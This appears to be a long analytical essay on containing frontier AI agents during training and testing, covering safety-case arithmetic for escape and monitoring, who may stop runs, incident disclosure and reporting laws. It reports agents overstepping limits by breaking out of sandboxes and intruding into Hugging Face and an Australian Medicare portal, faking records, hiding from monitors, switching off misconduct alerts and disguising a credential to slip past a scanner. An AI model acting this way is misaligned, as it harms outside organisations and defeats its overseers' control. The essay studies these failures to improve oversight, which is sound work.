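| Agents are unlikely to get out of the cluster. | Connection tests on the real machines that morning, and attacks on a copy by an equally strong model | Someone changes a service or a network rule, or substitutes a stronger checkpoint |
| If an agent gets out, the monitor will raise an alert in time. | Staged escapes, including kinds that the monitor's designers had never seen | The monitor goes down, or the model's reasoning becomes harder to read |
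| The person on call will stop the run. | Unannounced drills | The stop mechanism fails a test, or nobody trained is on call |

Let *e* be the chance that an agent escapes at some point in the three days, *d* the chance that the monitor then raises an alert in time, and *s* the chance that the person on call acts on it. The chance of harm is at most

*e* × (1 − *d* × *s*).

If *e* is 1 per cent, *d* is 95 per cent and the person always acts, the result is 1 in 2,000 and the claim holds. If the person acts only 80 per cent of the time, the result is about 1 in 420 and the claim fails. The developer needs *s*, the chance that the person acts, to be at least about 95 per cent.

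The third step is the weakest. OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June despite a correct alert. Drills could provide better evidence, but the developer would need about 56 consecutive drills without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that *s* is high enough. It would be easier to have the monitor stop the run automatically and require a person's approval to restart it, though colleagues would then lose some time to false alarms.

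The formula also treats an escape and a monitoring failure as unrelated. If an agent could switch off the monitor while escaping, the case would need another step to cover this.

### Who decides?

Under OpenAI's September guidelines, several senior people would decide whether a training run can begin. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it. The committee can also refuse a release. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a former employee who helped develop the training of models from human feedback, to the committee in September.

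Other companies also refer their hardest cases to senior decision-makers. Under the 2025 rules compared in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

None of these bodies can respond to an alert at three in the morning, so the staff on call have to. Any one of those staff should be able to stop a run, since a mistaken stop wastes only a few hours of computing, but restarting it after a serious alert should require agreement from someone outside the team.

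Vetoes also hold up safe runs. If three reviewers each wrongly block 10 per cent of them, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block 27 per cent. A reviewer should therefore have to say what evidence would lift the veto.

### When the team that wants the run judges the risk

Two of the reviewers in OpenAI's proposal, the research leader and the chief scientist, are also responsible for making the models more capable. The head of safety is not clearly independent either. In July, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president in charge of both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The interim head of safety systems reports to her, so any veto would come from within the same organisation.

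Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the change by saying that safety work needs "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He has a point, because a separate safety team may hear of a run only after everyone else has committed to it, and the people who want the run also know it best. But the pressure of a launch schedule is hard to resist from inside. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, as writing that the company "springs from one launch to the next" without enough care.

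Under OpenAI's guidelines, senior managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and any incident response, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the risk seriously, but also a reason to keep quiet about a near miss unless the review gives credit for reporting one.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a conflict of interest isn't the only problem. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use for too long. It doesn't say that the reviewers had any stake in the result, and they may just have had too many warnings to check.

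It makes sense for the team that wants the run to write the safety case, and for people whose targets don't depend on the run to look for flaws in it. Outsiders can do some of this review. In November, OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether the monitors would detect it.

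The assessors have limited contact with staff, though. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied, in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restriction matters because employees may know what a safety case leaves out.

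### Warnings before the breach

Some people at OpenAI objected before July. The best-supported account is a New York Times report, syndicated by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the breach, two employees told top executives by email that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say no further security measures followed.

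The newspaper saw the messages, which makes them much stronger evidence than a recollection. However, the employees are anonymous, and its report doesn't show that they predicted an attack on an outside company. The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises "a need to move faster".

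The Financial Times had reported something similar in July. According to OODA Loop's summary of the article, *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, some of the newspaper's sources said that OpenAI had been warned, after tests in which models escaped their environments, that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hack. This is closer to what happened, but it comes from unnamed people speaking after the event, who may remember the warning as more precise than it was.

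In its report, OpenAI confirms the alert in June and the earlier sightings of the message board. It concedes, as quoted by Axios, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The company had the information, and at least two employees had pressed for more monitoring, but it had no rule that made either of these enough to delay a test. In September, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that no competitive pressure should justify recklessness, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*. He added that OpenAI now writes explicit safety assessments before training runs that it expects to increase capabilities significantly.

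### What staff can do if they disagree

An employee who thinks a run is unsafe can tell a manager, use an internal reporting channel or write to the safety bodies. These routes can work. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns about deception and the model exceeding its authority.

Going outside the company is riskier. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of model designs to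 an outside safety researcher. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says he was told he had used "unsanctioned channels" to talk to a third party.

The public cannot tell who is right. A company has to protect its designs, and leaking them could be dangerous. But whatever the real reason for the dismissals, colleagues who watched them may become more cautious about what they say to anyone. The obvious remedy is an approved channel for sharing information. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced that month, employees are to share information with METR's embedded staff, except in listed categories such as model architectures, so an employee can know beforehand which conversations are allowed.

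If a researcher objects to a safety case, whoever approves the run should have to reply in writing and attach the objection to the case, so that the next reviewer sees it.

### The case against the controls

Controls slow safety research along with everything else. Researchers who study deception or test monitors need to run the most capable models, often with tools, on the same clusters that a pause closes. Giving safety work priority in the move to new environments, as OpenAI did, shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's security drive in April took researchers away from other work. If better-behaved models will eventually make containment unnecessary, these delays prolong the need for it.

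This is a good argument for narrow pauses. An experiment in which a model only writes text, with no tools and no way to run code, rarely needs to wait for a new sandbox. OpenAI's immediate pause after the breach did not cover such work. The argument is much weaker for a safety experiment that gives a model a command line, because the model can do as much damage there as in any other experiment.

The other objection, which the 2017 containment guidelines anticipated, is that staff work around rules they find arbitrary. This may leave the developer worse off than a looser rule that people follow would. Both companies seem to take this risk seriously. OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, and Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

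Enforcement of this kind catches people who forget a rule as well as those who evade it, but the rule is still arbitrary unless the developer gives the reason for it. If the rule is "No shared package store, because agents used ours to exchange messages and reach the internet", a researcher can apply it to a new case, or challenge it if the case is different. The developer should also count the exceptions people request. If it grants most of them, the rule is probably too broad.

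## Should the developer tell the public, and what should it say?

Unlike employees, the people whose computers an agent might attack can't read a safety case and object to it, and they usually learn of the danger only if the developer tells them. In August 2026, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which suggests that no rule required the disclosure.

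Telling the public is a separate decision from telling a victim. A developer may have a duty to tell a hacked organisation within hours, but have good reason to keep the details from everyone else until the flaw is fixed.

### What outsiders gain

Victims may not learn of an intrusion unless the developer discloses it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organisations Anthropic reached after its test incidents had not noticed the intrusion. An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion has no reason to change its passwords or look for the flaw that allowed it.

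A general warning helps less, because it doesn't name anything to repair. In December, after new tests of OpenAI's models, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to take old systems offline if they could not monitor or repair them, and to deal with flaws within hours instead of days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that he admitted none of this advice was new. But a warning can still change an organisation's priorities. For example, a manager who has put off replacing an old server for three years may find the money after learning when to expect the threat.

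Other developers can use a disclosure to check their own environments. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its records. OpenAI also disclosed that a model had attacked a real website during an evaluation with Irregular, an outside testing firm, because a supposedly isolated environment had internet access. According to SC Media, Irregular found that the same fault, in one evaluation scenario, caused the incidents its customers disclosed. Any customer that found the fault and kept quiet would have left the others exposed to it.

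A private message to the other companies might cause less drama, and it would reach the largest ones. But OpenAI doesn't have a list of every university, contractor and start-up that has connected a sandbox to a package store, so it couldn't warn them all privately.

Publicity also lets people hold a company to its word. Anthropic's promise to pause was public, which is why journalists could report in February that the company had withdrawn it. A promise that a company can withdraw is a weak constraint, but it's better than a secret one.

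The more serious difficulty is that developers can be punished for being candid. OpenAI had to apologise to an Australian parliamentary inquiry for a breach that it had found and reported itself, while a company that never searched its records would not have had to apologise. This is a good reason for reporting rules that bind every developer, but not for silence, because the victims need the information whether or not the developer is punished.

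### What a warning can cost

A warning may advertise the product. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) argues that the summer's break-ins were good publicity for OpenAI and Anthropic because the incidents showed how powerful the models were. On this view, calls for a coordinated slowdown also let the companies look responsible without doing much.

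Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei, its chief executive, to talk less about catastrophe, according to a report in The Information that Axios relayed, so they presumably didn't think such talk was good for business. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. These accounts don't establish the company's motives, and a warning could put off investors while impressing customers. A self-interested warning can also be true, so it is more useful to examine the evidence that came with it than the motive behind it.

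Announcing a model may also attract thieves, since attackers learn that its weights are worth stealing. Anthropic described Mythos as capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. Spies who follow the industry would probably have guessed this anyway, but a developer should still secure the weights before it describes the model. Anthropic began its security drive only around the time it announced Mythos Preview.

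An announcement could also speed up rivals by proving that a capability is possible, but they are close behind anyway. In 2026 the AISI found that two leading models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Staying silent would protect a lead of a few months at most, and defenders need those months to prepare. The developer can describe what its model does without explaining how it trained the model.

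The last drawback of telling the public is alarm that nobody can act on. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). People who already see AI as a risk gain little from hearing that an unnamed model might attack unnamed systems. A developer can reduce this alarm by telling people what to do, or by telling them clearly that they don't need to do anything yet.

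### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had already faced this choice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company showed samples of the model's fluent writing and warned that people could use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and promised to reconsider after six months.

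Many researchers objected. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others said it was preventing academics from studying the model while any well-funded group could build another. In August, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

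People still disagree about what the staged release of GPT-2 proved. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given researchers time to build detectors and OpenAI time to look for abuse. No one can test what an immediate release would have done, and machine-written spam is hard to recognise, so the lack of evidence of abuse is only weak evidence that there was none. The episode does show that when others can copy a model, withholding it only delays its spread, in this case by about six months.

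The GPT-2 case also shows how a warning that requires little sacrifice can make later ones less credible. OpenAI had no commercial product based on GPT-2, so it gave up little by withholding the full model, and outsiders could not test it. Anyone who concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger had a reason to discount its next warning.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the company's stated reason was fear that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. This fear was more specific than OpenAI's in 2019 and easier to test.

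The AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. One of those simulations represented only a small, weakly defended network, so the result supported Anthropic's concern but did not show that the model could break into well-defended networks.

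Gizmodo's complaint about publicity also applies here, since a model that people can't try may seem more impressive than one they can. Anthropic did give up sales to the general public but hasn't said how much that cost.

Another criticism is that a company that restricts a model chooses which defenders can use it to find their own flaws first. Other governments had to rely on what the Americans and the British told them. The restriction tightened in September with Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, the AISI's director, wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to that model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but hospitals and banks in other countries face the same attackers.

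The head start was also short. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model, presumably after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. On that test, Anthropic's restraint kept the ability out of circulation for about a month at most before a competitor had it too.

Restricting a model's customers doesn't make the model behave better. Anthropic's partners use the later Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards, so outsiders' safety depends on each partner's precautions. The damage Mythos 5 caused happened during tests, where the list of approved customers made no difference.

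### When is a warning credible?

A warning is informative if a developer with a dangerous model would be much more likely to issue it than a developer with an ordinary one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × P(warning | dangerous) ÷ P(warning | not dangerous).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 0.25) that a model is dangerous. Developers give up nothing by issuing a bare warning, so perhaps 90 per cent of those with a dangerous model would issue one, as would 60 per cent of those with an ordinary model who wanted attention. The warning is 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous, which raises the reader's estimate only to 27 per cent.

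Now suppose the developer also stops a valuable training run. Perhaps only half of developers with a dangerous model would do that, compared with 5 per cent of other developers. Developers with a dangerous model are then 10 times as likely to stop, so the estimated probability that this developer has one rises to 71 per cent.

The important measure of a pause is the developer's net loss, and enough praise may make up for the lost work. This makes OpenAI's announcements of August 2026 harder to judge. On 7 August, the company did not say how much work it was pausing or for how long, so readers could not estimate the loss. On 18 August, it disclosed the two-week pause in RL training and the hold on its largest run, and few companies would give up that much work for publicity.

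But OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, and it might have stopped work to reassure people regardless of what Astra could do. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had made them more urgent. OpenAI had also promised in its framework to halt at the Critical threshold, so carrying on would have broken a published commitment. The pause is therefore good evidence that the company was worried about something, but weaker evidence that Astra was Critical.

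A developer's statement deserves more trust when it goes against the developer's own interest. Anthropic gained nothing obvious by revealing that it had relied on one layer of defence, or that its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings. It could have blamed only the partner that built the environment.

### Outside reviewers

A statement that outsiders can check is better still, because readers don't have to guess the developer's motives. Outsiders made several checks after the August announcements, and some of the findings were unfavorable to OpenAI. METR disputed OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

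On 28 September the AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people install) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's own tests with decoy targets had suggested that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. Both results may be right, since the settings differ, but anyone who read only OpenAI's results would have formed too favourable a view of Astra.

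Outside evidence on Astra's ability came later. In December, the AISI reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network had stronger security than the one used in April, and nobody had planted a way in. This supports the part of OpenAI's August claim that Irregular's tests had left in doubt. But the safeguards were off, and Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team.

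Reviewers should be free to choose what to examine, see the original records and publish an unwelcome conclusion, because a review may not add much otherwise. METR had only some of these freedoms at OpenAI.

Governments can also restrict testing and disclosure. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in 2026, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the AISI, to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order. The centre continued testing. In September, ITPro relayed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the AISI until American authorities had tested them. Britain regained access before release the following month, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before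 Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned against assuming that any such arrangement is permanent.

A developer that wants people to believe its warnings should therefore arrange access for more than one reviewer, ideally in more than one country, before it has anything alarming to announce.

### Six things to include

A useful statement should answer six questions:

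- What can the model do? "Advanced cyber capabilities" tells a reader very little. "Finds unknown flaws in a current browser and uses them without help" is much clearer.
- What is the evidence? The developer should give test results and the number of attempts, and say who ran the tests.
- What has stopped? Readers need to know which kinds of work are on hold, since when, and what continues.
- What protects outsiders now? This covers controls already in force, with planned ones listed separately, and anything outsiders should do themselves.
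- What remains uncertain? The developer should include facts that could make the situation better or worse than it appears.
- What must be true before work resumes? The condition should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer met it.

A complete statement about an imaginary model could be short: "Our new model found and used previously unknown flaws in 3 of 12 up-to-date server programs, in tests that one outside firm repeated. On Monday we stopped every run that lets the model execute code. Text-only work continues. The model has no route to the internet. We have told the makers of the affected programs about the flaws. We don't know whether the model could defeat an active security team. We will resume the code-executing runs after two outside teams have each tried for two weeks to reach the internet from the new cluster and failed."

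The table shows how four real statements score on these questions. A 2 means a clear answer, a 1 means a partial answer, and a 0 means no answer. A link to a published report counts as evidence, but a promise to publish one doesn't.

| | OpenAI, 7 August | OpenAI, 18 August | Anthropic, 31 August | AISI, 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2: defines the Critical threshold | 1: names the threshold only | 1: calls Mythos a target for strong attackers | 1: describes what agents did |
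| Evidence | 1: mentions tests and experts, gives no results | 0: promises a report | 2: incidents, searches and an experiment | 2: links to its incident report |
| What has stopped | 1: unspecified Astra work | 2: two-week RL pause, largest run on hold | 2: evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | 2: highest-risk cyber evaluations |
| Protection now | 1: several controls still on the way | 2: isolation and monitoring, with response times | 2: blocking classifier and partner rules | 2: internet limits and live monitoring |
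| Uncertainty | 2: preliminary, cannot rule out Critical | 1: says Astra "may" be Critical | 2: lists open questions | 1: says work remains |
| Conditions for resuming | 1: unspecified security requirements | 1: "more evidence of alignment" | 1: review or a newer classifier, for some environments | 2: three changes promised in August |
| Total out of 12 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

Another reader might change several of these scores by a point, so the totals are only a rough guide. The four posts also had different purposes. OpenAI published its first post the day after it concluded it could not rule out Critical, and waiting weeks for a fuller account would have been wrong. Anthropic and the AISI were reporting on incidents they had already disclosed.

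The companies did worst at stating their conditions for resuming. OpenAI said on 18 August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before it started its largest run, but it did not say how much or what kind. It started the run ten days later, and outsiders had no standard for judging whether that was too soon. The AISI did better because it had committed to three changes before it resumed its riskiest evaluations, and then reported on each.

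People can easily drop the uncertainty from a statement when they repeat it. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, but Fortune reported that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI did not make that finding until September. A developer can make this mistake less likely by putting the doubt in the same sentence as the claim.

Readers can also miss a fact because of where it appears in a post. Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic had not said when its pause on external evaluations would end. Anthropic's post does say that those evaluations had resumed, but in a passage about rules for partners, well after its account of the pause.

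None of the three company posts tells an ordinary organisation what to do. A statement can also score well and still be incomplete. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented a break-in at an Australian government website. Six days later, the company published a post about the growing risks of its models and the importance of transparency, but the only intrusion it mentioned was the one at Hugging Face.

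### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

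The flaw let anyone run commands on the server through its public interface without a password. The agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in.

| Period | Length | What happened |
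|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet found the break-in in its records. |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew, but did not tell the agency. |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | The agency found the email, confirmed the flaw and disconnected the portal. |

The middle period is the hardest to defend. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server and Services Australia didn't. Nothing in the published documents suggests that anybody else used it, but the agency could not guard against that or start checking its logs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

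ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". It is reasonable to check the facts before accusing someone publicly or making a claim about the cause. But the agency only needed to know that a model had probably entered a specific server, along with the date and route, and it could have tested that claim itself in days. Kwon later conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

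OpenAI caused further delay by emailing a public mailbox for security tips at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a routine check. The agency was slow as well. It rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. A phone call to the agency's head of security would have avoided some of the delay.

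The case also shows how a victim's interests can conflict with the public's. On 18 September, the agency's security chief planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. Officials may have wanted time to check their logs, but they were also worried about the news coverage. A victim should be able to ask for a delay while it repairs a flaw, but it shouldn't be able to block publication indefinitely, because other organisations may be exposed in the same way. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, handles a similar conflict by normally giving the vendor 90 days' notice before publishing.

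The AISI was much quicker with its own incident. It contained it on 28 July, within about an hour of discovering it, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, and published its report a week later. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, the institute also told GitHub, where the agents had left material, and worked with the site to remove it and notify affected users. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which was searching billions of old runs while the AISI had 122 recent ones to examine, but the size of the search explains only the first 54 days of OpenAI's delay.

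OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025. By October, it had contacted more than 100 organisations worldwide. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover, or will soon cover, the largest developers: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its accompanying code of practice.

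| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| What to report | "Critical safety incidents" | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
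| How soon | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Models used only internally | Covered | Probably covered, since the law largely follows California's | Unclear if the developer never puts the model on the EU market |

California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Three involve harm: injury or death after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Large developers must also regularly send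 the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default interval is three months.

In the EU, the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, and two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's own reporting duty applies either way. The Act mainly concerns models on the EU market, while the code covers risk management throughout a model's life, including development. OpenAI states that its compliance process covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight.

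These laws probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. OpenAI's summary of its legal duties defines a severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and a copied settings file falls far below that threshold. OpenAI did not report that the agent had deceived it. The July attack on Hugging Face is more likely to fall under California's rule on deception, since some agents had faked records, but lawyers could argue over whether this showed a greater catastrophic risk.

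Even when the laws apply, the developer reports to a government body. None of the three laws requires it to tell the organisation its model broke into, and California exempts the incident reports from its public records law. A rule written for victims would need a much lower threshold and a short deadline. If a 72-hour deadline like New York's had run from 12 August in the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

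A reporting deadline that starts at discovery never begins for a developer that doesn't search its records. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The rule would work better if it also required developers to keep complete records of what their agents do and to search those records regularly.

California's act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives outsiders a little more reason to believe even a voluntary announcement, since a company would risk a penalty for inventing a danger or denying a real one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

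### What a developer may keep back

A developer can reasonably withhold details that help attackers far more than anyone else. These include passwords, the location of the model weights, the placement of traps and the exact behaviour that sets off its monitors. They also include the working steps of an attack, at least until the people responsible have repaired the flaw. Victims' names should normally stay private unless the victims agree or other people need the names to protect themselves.

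A detailed description of a sandbox may also end up in the training data of the next model that runs inside it. Models can already infer a good deal without one. In an AISI experiment published in April, an agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite measures meant to prevent this. A developer should withhold the specifics of a sandbox and assume that an agent will learn the general design.

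The developer can also fairly withhold commercial secrets, such as a model's architecture, because outsiders rarely need them to judge whether a run is safe. Commercial secrecy does not justify omitting that an incident happened, how many organisations it affected, whether the monitors missed it or which work continues. Those facts may embarrass the company, but they help an attacker very little.

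If a detail is too sensitive to publish but matters to the argument, the developer can show it to an independent reviewer and say publicly that it did. Similarly, California's act requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the complete version for five years.

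## Is a system safe if it is kept inside the company?

A developer can hold back a whole model as well as details about it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that people at both companies disagreed about what to do with their strongest models. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new models. Others thought the problems could be fixed.

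Almost all of this comes from unnamed sources. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, some of them outside the companies, and doesn't say how many hold each view. These sources also made the claims that the models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that the most advanced ones write misleading reasoning for their monitors.

The models' ability is easier to check than whether they respect limits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, two tools for checking proofs by computer, said they had verified it. But a correct proof does not show whether the model respects limits.

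An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI had made a similar point in August, when it wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Neither company announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Axios report.

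Keeping a model internal reduces misuse, because criminals can't sign up as customers. It doesn't stop the model from taking unauthorised actions or a thief from stealing the weights.

### Why internal use undoes containment

A sandbox protects outsiders by denying the model access to the internet, passwords and other people's files. An employee who wants the model to do useful work has to restore much of that access. To fix the company's software, the model needs access to the code. To run experiments, it needs data, processors and permission to start jobs. The code it writes may also run later on machines outside the sandbox, with somebody else's permissions.

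Developers have a strong incentive to use their models internally, even models they never plan to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release but that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

In November, OpenAI described four kinds of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI relies less on sandboxing and more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. It watches for attempts to get around safety limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. After release, it also has to deal with misuse by large numbers of customers.

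The change is sensible because a tight sandbox would prevent much of the work. But it makes safety depend on controls that are harder to verify than a blocked connection. METR and Redwood Research had found ways for agents to hide from OpenAI's monitors, and in two internal coding tasks, agents had turned off alerts about misconduct.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of internal use going wrong. It describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave the model limited internal access under monitoring, then paused that access after seeing failures that its existing evaluations had missed.

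One failure happened while a model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up, but this one found a flaw in the sandbox after an hour.

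OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't take the information back.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. It disguised a login credential and got it past a scanner that was supposed to stop the model from using it. The model openly described what it was doing in its comments and reasoning, but the scanner checked each action separately and could not use that evidence.

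OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The company replayed a small set of earlier cases to check the changes. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

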